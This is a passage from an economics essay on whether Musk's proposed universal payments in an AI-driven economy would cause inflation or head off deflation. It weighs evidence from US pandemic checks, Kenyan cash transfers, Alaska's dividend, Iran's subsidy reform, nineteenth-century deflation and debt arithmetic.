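Bernanke and Blanchard, by contrast, emphasize supply. Their model has equations for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run inflation expectations. They fed in energy prices, food prices, job vacancies per unemployed worker, and Google searches for the word "shortage". Then they calculated how inflation would have behaved if each had stayed at a normal level. Shortages were the main source of inflation in the spring of 2021, and energy prices explained much of the rise from late 2021 to mid-2022. Tight labor markets, which Blanchard had warned about before the third round of checks, added little to inflation at first.

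But the model doesn't include the checks separately. If a family spent its check on a used car when cars were already hard to find, the model counts the purchase as part of a shortage. Bernanke and Blanchard still think demand drove the early rise in energy and food prices, and that US fiscal and monetary policy was part of the reason. Their results and those of de Soyres and colleagues can both be right, because Bernanke and Blanchard show which prices pushed inflation up, while de Soyres and colleagues were asking why people were spending so much.

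Cars are a good example. Shortages of computer chips and other parts cut US vehicle production from an annual rate of 11.7 million in July 2020 to under 9 million by the fall of 2021. Meanwhile, people who were avoiding restaurants and travel bought more durable goods. Car prices jumped, but prices in the industries that lost business didn't fall to match. Bernanke and Blanchard explain that a factory at full capacity can respond to extra demand only by raising prices, while a business with spare capacity can respond to weak demand by producing less at the same price. So in the short run, when some things become scarce, the general price level can rise even if people shift their spending without increasing it.

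Lorenzoni (2025), in *What Caused U.S. Postpandemic Inflation?*, extended the model so that federal deficits could cause shortages. In the extended model, deficits accounted for 2.4 points of inflation that Bernanke and Blanchard had attributed to shortages. This figure is a total for five years, so it isn't directly comparable with the similar figure from de Soyres and colleagues, which covers one year. Lorenzoni also found that most of the original model's estimated effects on inflation were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

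Dynan and Elmendorf, in *Fiscal policy and the pandemic-era surge in US inflation*, put more of the blame on demand. They argue that the relief pushed spending beyond what the economy could produce, and that supply problems after the initial shock of COVID-19 played a smaller role. They also recall that many policymakers had expected output to rise with demand, without much change in inflation. Musk makes a similar prediction about a much larger payment, although he expects the extra output for a different reason.

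*Does Unconventional Monetary and Fiscal Policy Contribute to the COVID Inflation Surge*, a 2024 Bank of Canada paper, however, used several methods and found that pandemic policy had no effect on US inflation. It concludes that the stimulus raised inflation by increasing demand but lowered it by the same amount through supply. That would support Musk's claim, but one of the methods compares regions within the US, which can miss a price rise that is the same everywhere.

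Inflation was also high in countries that sent out no universal checks. The Chicago Fed placed the US in the middle of the industrialized countries by how much inflation had accelerated. Food and energy contributed most in Europe, while durable goods contributed an unusually large share in the US. So the checks can't be the whole explanation, although countries with more stimulus tended to have larger increases.

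How the relief was funded may have mattered as much as the amount. Anderson and Leeper argue in *A Fiscal Accounting of COVID Inflation* that inflation would have risen much less if Congress had also passed taxes or spending cuts to pay for the relief. They rely on the fiscal theory of the price level, but the simpler theory that taxes reduce spending also implies lower inflation.

The three relief laws cost about 23 percent of a year's GDP, or 15 percent without the last one. If they added 2.5 points to inflation, a universal income costing 10 percent of GDP, enough for $1,000 a month per adult, would proportionally add between 1 and 2 points. That is far less than the 14 percent rise in prices that constant velocity implies if output stays flat. However, people saved much of the pandemic money, and they would probably spend more of a payment that they expected every month for life. Larger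 checks would also run into more shortages. I therefore expect a permanent payment would add more than 2 points, though probably less than 14.

### Cash in Kenyan villages

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that large payments needn't raise prices. It reports an experiment run with the charity GiveDirectly in western Kenya, in an area with 653 villages and about 300,000 people. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. Households qualified if they lived under a thatched roof, as about a third did. Each recipient household got the money by phone in three installments over eight months, and the total equaled three quarters of its usual annual spending. In the villages that received money, the payments equaled about 16 percent of local GDP in the peak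 year.

Recipients and their neighbors shop in the same markets, so comparing them wouldn't reveal an effect on prices. The researchers therefore also varied the amount of money by area. In some randomly chosen groups of villages, two thirds of the villages received payments, and in the others one third did. The researchers then collected more than 320,000 prices for 70 products.

Prices rose by 0.1 percent on average. Even in the months when the most money was arriving near a market, the estimated rise was below 1 percent. But output rose a lot. Business revenue went up by 65 percent in villages that received money and by 48 percent in villages that didn't. A year and a half after the payments began, households that got nothing were spending 13 percent more. Each dollar of cash added about $2.50 to local output, though this estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be below $1.

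Businesses managed this with very little new investment. The typical shop or workshop was run by its owner alone, and the average business outside farming had fewer than two customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for people to bring grain can serve more customers without buying another mill. Egger and colleagues call this explanation plausible but speculative.

Trade with other areas also helped keep prices down. A shopkeeper who doubles the price of soap will lose customers if a trader can bring in more at the old price. The main road from the port of Mombasa to Uganda runs through the area, and prices rose slightly more in markets harder to reach. But trade was only part of the reason, because about four fifths of the spending went on what local people produced.

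Donors outside the area funded the payments, so nobody there had to cut their spending to pay taxes for them. That should have made the payments more inflationary locally. But outside money also let the villages buy goods from the rest of Kenya without selling anything in return. And the program was worth less than 0.1 percent of Kenya's GDP, too little for the central bank to react to. The US can't fund a national income from outside. If it creates dollars for everyone, Americans will have to produce most of what those dollars buy.

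Labor and land, whose supply was harder to expand, may have become more expensive. Hourly wages rose by about a quarter among households that received no cash, and estimated land prices were 9 to 14 percent higher, but the evidence for both is weak.

Experiments elsewhere have had similar results. *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reviewed studies of payments worth between 3 and 27 percent of village spending or income, and most found no effect on prices. But in the Philippines, the price of eggs rose by 6 to 8 percent in villages where nearly every household received money. Because Musk's checks would go to everyone, those villages are a better guide to their effect than villages where a third of households received money.

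### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident, including children, since 1982. The dividend is permanent and universal, as Musk's checks would be, but it is small, ranging from $331 to $2,072 between 1982 and 2015. The state pays it from the returns on its oil fund, not with newly created money.

Jones and Marinescu estimated the dividend's effect on prices by comparing Alaska with a weighted average of other states (56 percent Minnesota, 35 percent Maryland and 9 percent Colorado) that had about the same average inflation before 1982. From then until 2015, inflation was 0.2 points a year higher in Alaska than in the comparison group, but the range of uncertainty runs from 0.5 points lower to 1 point higher. Over 34 years, the dividend would have left prices 15 percent lower at one end of that range and nearly 40 percent higher at the other.

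Average inflation may also be the wrong thing to measure. A steady dividend raises incomes once, when it starts, so it should raise the price level once rather than every year. If the dividend had permanently raised Alaskan prices by 5 percent in 1982, average inflation over the whole period would have been only about 0.15 percentage points higher, which is too small a difference for this method to detect.

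Jones and Marinescu also compared price levels from 1982 to 1986. With 1981 prices set at 100, Alaska's averaged about 4.5 points above those of the artificial state, a gap just large enough to be statistically significant. But it isn't convincing evidence of an effect, because prices in the two had followed different paths before 1982. The gap was also larger for goods that Alaska trades with other states than for local services, the opposite of what one would expect if Alaskans' extra spending had caused it. An oil boom in the early 1980s could have raised prices too. Jones and Marinescu had expected a small effect, based on the experiments in poorer countries, and found little reason to change their minds.

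### Iran's payments

Iran's program was much larger. In December 2010 the government began paying nearly everyone in the country 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate. An average-sized household received the equivalent of two thirds of the minimum wage. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad wanted to redistribute income and decided that the most effective way was to replace energy subsidies with cash (Salehi-Isfahani 2015). Energy prices rose to between 1.6 and 9 times their old levels, depending on the fuel. Funding cash payments this way requires no new taxes (Economic Research Forum 2017).

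Iran's inflation rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to more than 30 percent in 2013, but the payments were only one of several causes. The subsidy cuts raised prices directly. If energy makes up 5 percent of household spending and its price quadruples, the cost of living rises by 15 percent even if nobody receives cash. In 2012, the United States and Europe tightened sanctions on Iran's oil exports and banks. The rial lost more than half its value on the open market that year, which made imports far more expensive.

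The payments probably made things worse, because they cost more than the higher energy prices brought in. Salehi-Isfahani concluded in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that cash transfers must pay for themselves and not depend on the general budget.

The timing gives a rough idea of how much each cause mattered. Inflation was already above 20 percent in 2011, before the worst of the sanctions, so the subsidy cuts and the payments must explain much of the first increase. Inflation then fell below 10 percent in 2016 and 2017, although the payments continued, and rose again after the US reimposed sanctions in 2018. That suggests the payments alone weren't enough to keep inflation high. But prices had roughly tripled by 2016 while the payment had stayed at 455,000 rials, so by then it added much less to people's spending.

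*Cash instead of subsidy*, a study of Iranian households, found that poverty fell in the first two years but that inflation was counteracting the gains. A fixed payment buys less as prices rise, which limits its effect on inflation. If Iran had raised the payment in line with prices, the government would have had to find more rials every year. A government sending Musk's checks would face the same choice between letting them lose value and finding more money each year to raise them.

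### Which conditions mattered?

| | Size | Funding | Duration | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Checks of about $800 billion, within relief worth 23% of GDP | Borrowing, with much of the debt bought by the Fed and banks | Three checks in a year | About 2.5 points of inflation from all the relief, by two estimates |
| Kenya | 16% of local GDP in the peak year | Donors | One-time, in three installments | Up 0.1% |
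| Alaska | $331 to $2,072 per person a year | Returns on an oil fund | Since 1982 | Too imprecise to say |
| Iran | Two thirds of the minimum wage for an average household | Higher energy prices, then partly the general budget | From 2010, at a fixed amount | Hard to separate from subsidy cuts and sanctions |

Inflation was highest in the two places where a national government paid everyone without fully funding the payments. Those governments also faced supply shocks that Alaska and the Kenyan villages didn't, so four cases can't show how much of the difference is due to funding.

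The size of a cash program matters partly because it determines how much of the extra demand outside suppliers can meet. A group of villages can buy from the rest of Kenya, but Kenya as a whole would have found it much harder to absorb payments worth 16 percent of its GDP. Checks of $40,000 for every American adult would cost more than twice what the country imports in a year. Trade can also spread inflation. De Soyres and colleagues estimate that American stimulus added about half a percentage point to inflation in Britain, which had its own large relief program.

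Spare capacity is the condition closest to Musk's argument. He expects mass unemployment, which would leave many people idle, but laid-off programmers can't quickly produce more electricity or housing. Idle machines would help, such as robot factories that could double their hours as soon as orders came in. AI companies are currently competing for chips and electricians, so their situation is closer to that of carmakers during the 2021 shortages than to that of a Kenyan mill with spare capacity.

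Spare capacity also runs out. The mill owner can serve more customers only until there is no idle time left, and then needs another mill. One-time payments in Kenya didn't use up the spare capacity, but permanent checks that rose with incomes eventually would.

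## Are falling prices the greater danger, as Musk says?

That depends on why prices fall. Deflation does a lot of harm when prices fall because people have too little to spend, and much less when they fall because goods get cheaper to make. Musk expects the second kind, but the best argument for the checks he proposes applies to the first.

Suppose a machine replaces a truck driver who earned $50,000. The economy can carry as much freight as before, but the driver can no longer buy as much. If this happens to enough people, companies will be able to make more while their customers can afford less, so the companies will have to cut prices to sell their goods. Giving the driver a $50,000 check would only restore the spending the layoff removed, so it wouldn't cause inflation even if output didn't grow. Unlike the argument in Musk's April post, this one doesn't depend on abundance.

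### Lost wages and lost sales

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turned the idea into a model of companies competing in one industry. Each automated job reduces the industry's sales:

lost sales = wage × share of the wage not replaced × share of income that workers spend on the industry's products

In one of their examples, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Replacing a worker who earned $100 therefore costs the industry $35 in sales. The AI costs $30, so the company saves $70. If seven companies share the market equally, the one that automates loses only $5 in sales, and its rivals lose the other $30. So each company automates more than would be best for all of them together.

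Output doesn't change in the basic model, so lower spending means lower prices. A universal income raises spending again, which supports Musk, although companies go on automating just as much. (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task.)

The basic model also assumes that the companies' owners spend nothing on the industry's products. That may be roughly right for one industry, since a shareholder with an extra million dollars won't buy many more pizzas. For a whole economy, the same assumption would mean that owners leave their profits idle.

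### What do the owners do with the money?

The $70 the company saves goes to its customers as lower prices or to its owners as profit. Customers can spend their savings on something else. If the owners buy yachts or build data centers, their money becomes someone else's income, and total spending doesn't fall. If they buy existing shares or land, the sellers get the money and face the same choice. Total spending falls only if somebody holds on to the money, which would show up as lower velocity.

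Models of automation often have owners invest what they save. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), income from AI pays for further investment, so a shift of income from workers to the owners of machines can speed up growth. But investment may become less attractive as machines accumulate. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a case where automation raises output, consumption and the capital stock while the return on capital falls. If owners kept saving after the best projects were gone, interest rates would have to fall before anyone would borrow the money. Musk's lost-demand problem would become serious if rates reached zero and the money still went unused.

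AI companies are currently borrowing heavily to build data centers rather than hoarding money. The Market Monetarist's *The Forgotten Greenspan Rule* reports that labor's share of US national income, adjusted for the business cycle, stayed between 75.9 and 81.4 percent from 1963 to 2019, then fell below that range as profits took off. Yet the economy isn't short of demand. The author's rule, which compares total spending with a target, called for the Fed to raise interest rates in December.

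Even if owners did hoard, universal checks would for a long time add much more spending than the hoarding removed. American employers pay roughly $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits. If AI eliminated a tenth of that and the money went to owners, who spent 50 cents of each dollar where the workers had spent 90, total spending would fall by $640 billion a year. Checks of $1,000 a month for every adult would add about $2.9 trillion if people spent 90 percent of the money, more than four times as much. If all wages disappeared, spending would fall by $6.4 trillion, and checks of $40,000 a year would add $9.7 trillion. Any spending from the checks beyond what was lost adds to demand, and only extra output can keep it from causing inflation.

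### Ellen Brown's defense

Ellen Brown, a lawyer who founded the Public Banking Institute, gives the fullest defense of the checks on these grounds. Machines don't need food, clothing or medical treatment, she argues, so people must have the money to buy what machines make. Otherwise there will be "too little money chasing too many goods". She thinks the checks are essential to prevent a spiral in which falling prices lead to layoffs and layoffs push prices down further. Her example is the Great Depression, when food rotted in the fields while unemployed people went hungry.

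Brown is right that new money need not raise prices much when workers and factories are idle. In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), the American economist Irving Fisher observed that local emergency money had revived trade without raising the price level. He also thought that people who complained of overproduction were usually “mistaking too little money for too much goods”. But she assumes that prices would fall for lack of demand. In the future Musk describes, they would fall mainly because machines had made goods cheaper to produce, and companies can stay profitable at lower prices if their costs fall too.

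Brown wants the Treasury to issue the money itself, free of interest, as Abraham Lincoln did with the paper dollars known as greenbacks. She says the national debt can never be repaid under the present system, because banks create the money they lend but not the money to pay the interest. She is mistaken, because banks pay out much of the interest they receive as wages, dividends and interest to depositors, and borrowers can earn those dollars again.

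Greenbacks are also an awkward precedent, since American consumer prices rose by about 75 percent during the Civil War. Brown admits that the American colonies tended to print too much paper money. She thinks the danger has passed because AI and robots will produce so much, but that defense depends on the same forecast as Musk's claim.

### “Massive disinflation”

Musk made this argument within days of his first post. In a post that Brown quotes, he wrote that in a normal economy new money just raises the price of existing output, so people “do NOT get more stuff”. But if AI and robots massively increased output, he argued, the government would have to issue dollars to people to avoid “massive disinflation”.

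Musk must have meant deflation rather than disinflation. Disinflation, a slowing of inflation, is no danger, since the Fed is trying to achieve it by raising interest rates, and it can at most leave prices flat. In June Musk used the right word, writing that “we will desperately be fighting deflation”, as the Miami Herald reported.

Many analysts expect AI to cause disinflation but not deflation. *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (Pringle, 2025) cites Rick Rieder of the investment company BlackRock, who expected AI to lower unit costs and raise output, and Ron Insana of the investment company Schroders, who noted that new technology makes specific goods and services cheaper. *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals* (Pringle, 2026) describes a different mechanism, proposed by Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus finance professor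 at the Wharton School. He thinks AI agents could haggle over phone bills and move people's savings to better accounts, which would hurt companies that rely on customers not bothering to switch. He had expected online comparison shopping to intensify competition too, but admits that the results were mixed because people still had to do the switching.

These forecasts don't refute Musk, because none of them assumes an economy eleven times as large.

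### Prices from 1866 to 1914

Steve Hanke has pointed to two periods of American history that show an economy can grow whether prices are falling or rising. Consumer prices fell by roughly 40 percent between 1866 and 1897, or a little under 2 percent a year. They then rose by about 20 percent between 1897 and 1914. Output grew by about 3 or 4 percent a year in both periods.

The main difference was the money supply. After the Civil War, the government limited the supply of greenbacks until, by 1879, they were again worth their face value in gold. From then on, the country was on the gold standard, so the quantity of money depended on the stock of gold. *Good versus Bad Deflation* (Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish, 2004) shows that world gold production was low and flat from 1870 to 1890, then grew after discoveries in South Africa, Australia and North America. US money growth picked up after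 1896, and prices rose.

Falling prices may have helped end the deflation. The Treasury paid $20.67 for an ounce of gold regardless of other prices, so mining became more profitable as wages and equipment got cheaper. If robots lowered prices today, a similar correction wouldn't follow, because the Fed, not gold mining, determines how much money is created.

Musk's rule doesn't fit the first period very well. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz estimated that the money supply grew by roughly 6 percent a year between 1879 and 1897, faster than output, yet prices fell. Velocity was falling, probably because more Americans were opening bank accounts and paying cash for things they had once made or bartered for.

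Bordo and colleagues studied the deflation in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880, using a statistical model to separate the effects of productivity, money and other demand on prices and output. They found that both productivity gains and tight money lowered prices, and that tight money did little harm to output, so they called the deflation “primarily good”. However, they assumed that productivity gains can't lower prices permanently under a gold standard, because a country with cheap goods exports more, takes in gold and ends up with more money. Their study therefore can't show that abundance alone would keep prices falling.

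*Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold* found both good and bad deflation in the United States, and Bordo and Redish concluded in *Is Deflation depressing?* that a simple division into good and bad doesn't capture the period. The early 1890s brought severe recessions. NBER's *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004) notes that farmers believed crop prices were falling faster than the prices of the manufactured goods they bought. Most people had not expected the deflation when they borrowed.

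### When falling prices do harm

Fisher explained how deflation and debt make each other worse. Suppose a baker on the island owes $40, which is worth ten loaves at $4 each. All the island's debtors become nervous and sell whatever they can to repay their loans, which pushes the price of a loaf down to $2.50. The baker repays $10, but the remaining $30 is now worth twelve loaves. “The more the debtors pay, the more they owe”, Fisher wrote. Bankruptcies and layoffs follow, people hoard cash, and prices fall again. He added that deflation does much less damage when people don't start out with heavy debts.

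Now suppose the price falls because new ovens let every baker make twice as many loaves. At $2 a loaf, the bakers still take in $200 between them, so a $40 loan is no harder to repay than before. The monetary economist George Selgin has long argued for this reason that central banks should let prices fall when productivity rises. But his argument assumes that borrowers share in the gains. A baker who loses her job to the ovens still owes $40 and has no income. Musk predicts this situation for millions of people with mortgages.

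Deflation can also leave a central bank unable to cut rates far enough, since people would rather hold cash than accept a rate much below zero. If prices fall by 5 percent a year, borrowers at a zero rate still pay 5 percent after adjusting for inflation. That is 4 points too high if the inflation-adjusted neutral rate is 1 percent, so spending drops and prices fall faster. But if an AI boom had raised the neutral rate to 7 percent, the Fed would need to set its rate at about 2 percent and would still have room to cut. The same deflation is therefore much more dangerous in a slump than in the boom Musk expects.

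The historical evidence is fairly reassuring. Borio, Erdem and colleagues (2015), in *The costs of deflations*, a BIS study, compared growth in output per person across 38 economies:

| Period | Growth in years of deflation | Growth in years of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1920–1938 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Deflation coincided with much slower growth only between the wars, mainly in the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1933, US consumer prices fell by almost a quarter and output by almost a third. Falling property prices did more harm, with cumulative growth about 10 percentage points lower in the five years after property prices peaked. Fisher's theory predicts that high debt makes falling consumer prices more harmful. Borio and colleagues found little sign of this, though they had few cases to test it on. If land became more expensive in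 an AI boom, as it well might, the country would avoid the most damaging kind of deflation.

But we can't infer much from this about deflation as fast as Musk's. If the elevenfold rise in output from his July example took ten years and money rose fivefold, prices would fall by about 7.6 percent a year at constant velocity. Lasting deflations before 1914 averaged 2.5 percent a year. In Japan, the main case since the Second World War, prices fell by only 4 percent in total between 1998 and 2012. People can plan for falling prices they expect, but a 30-year mortgage signed before the boom would become very hard to repay from an income that didn't grow in dollars.

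### Would deflation ease the national debt?

No, although the growth that caused it might. Musk told Nikhil Kamath that deflation would take interest rates to zero, “and then the debt is a smaller problem than it is”. Fortune objected that deflation makes the debt heavier in real terms, because the government has to repay it in more valuable dollars. That is true, but a government pays its debts from taxes on the whole economy, so its debt has to be compared with nominal GDP:

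new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + nominal GDP growth) + deficit before interest

If output grows by 20 percent and prices fall by 5 percent, nominal GDP still grows by 14 percent (1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14). Take a debt of 100 percent of GDP, close to what the US owes lenders outside the government, with an average interest rate of 3.5 percent and a deficit before interest of 3 percent of GDP. This is where the debt would stand after a year:

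| Output growth | Change in prices | Nominal GDP growth | Debt as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5% | 14% | 94% |
| 20% | +2% | 22% | 88% |
| 6% | −5% | 1% | 106% |
| 3% | +2% | 5% | 102% |
| 3% | −5% | −2% | 109% |

At every growth rate, deflation leaves the debt ratio higher than 2 percent inflation would. If prices fell by 5 percent a year, output would have to grow by about 12 percent a year to keep the ratio from rising.

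Lower interest rates would help, as Musk says, but only slowly, because the government has already fixed the rate on most of its debt for years. It paid $1.22 trillion in interest in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Pringle's 2025 article. Deflation could bring rates near zero, but it would also hold down nominal GDP. If output grew by 20 percent and prices fell by 17 percent, nominal GDP would barely change, and the debt ratio would still rise by the size of the deficit, even if the government paid no interest.

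Rapid growth may not be enough either. Investors who could earn 20 percent from robots wouldn't lend to the Treasury at 3.5 percent, so the Treasury might have to pay far more on new borrowing. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls, and it would shrink if machines replaced workers and Congress didn't tax the machines' owners instead. The table also leaves out the checks. If the government borrowed to pay every adult $1,000 a month, it would add about 10 percent of GDP to the debt each year at first, and the debt would rise relative to GDP instead of falling to 94 percent.

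### Would deflation call for checks?

The Fed could deal with most deflation by cutting rates and buying bonds, and helicopter money would be available if those failed. None of this requires a permanent payment, let alone one large enough to live on.

Musk has a better point about very fast growth. If output grew by 20 percent a year and the Fed wanted 2 percent inflation, the money supply would have to grow by about 22 percent a year at constant velocity. That is about $19,500 in new money per adult in the first year. The Treasury could send it out as checks without pushing inflation above the target. But banks could also create the money by lending, or the Fed could create less and let prices fall gently, as David Beckworth has suggested. The amount the Treasury could send would change every year with growth, bank lending and velocity, so the checks couldn't guarantee anyone a fixed income.

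Lower interest rates wouldn't do much for the truck driver, since no bank will lend to someone with no income. Checks would help, and they would raise spending more reliably than rate cuts if owners were hoarding their profits. But a tax on those idle profits could pay for the checks. That would move money from owners who weren't spending it to people who would, which would end the shortage of demand without creating new money.
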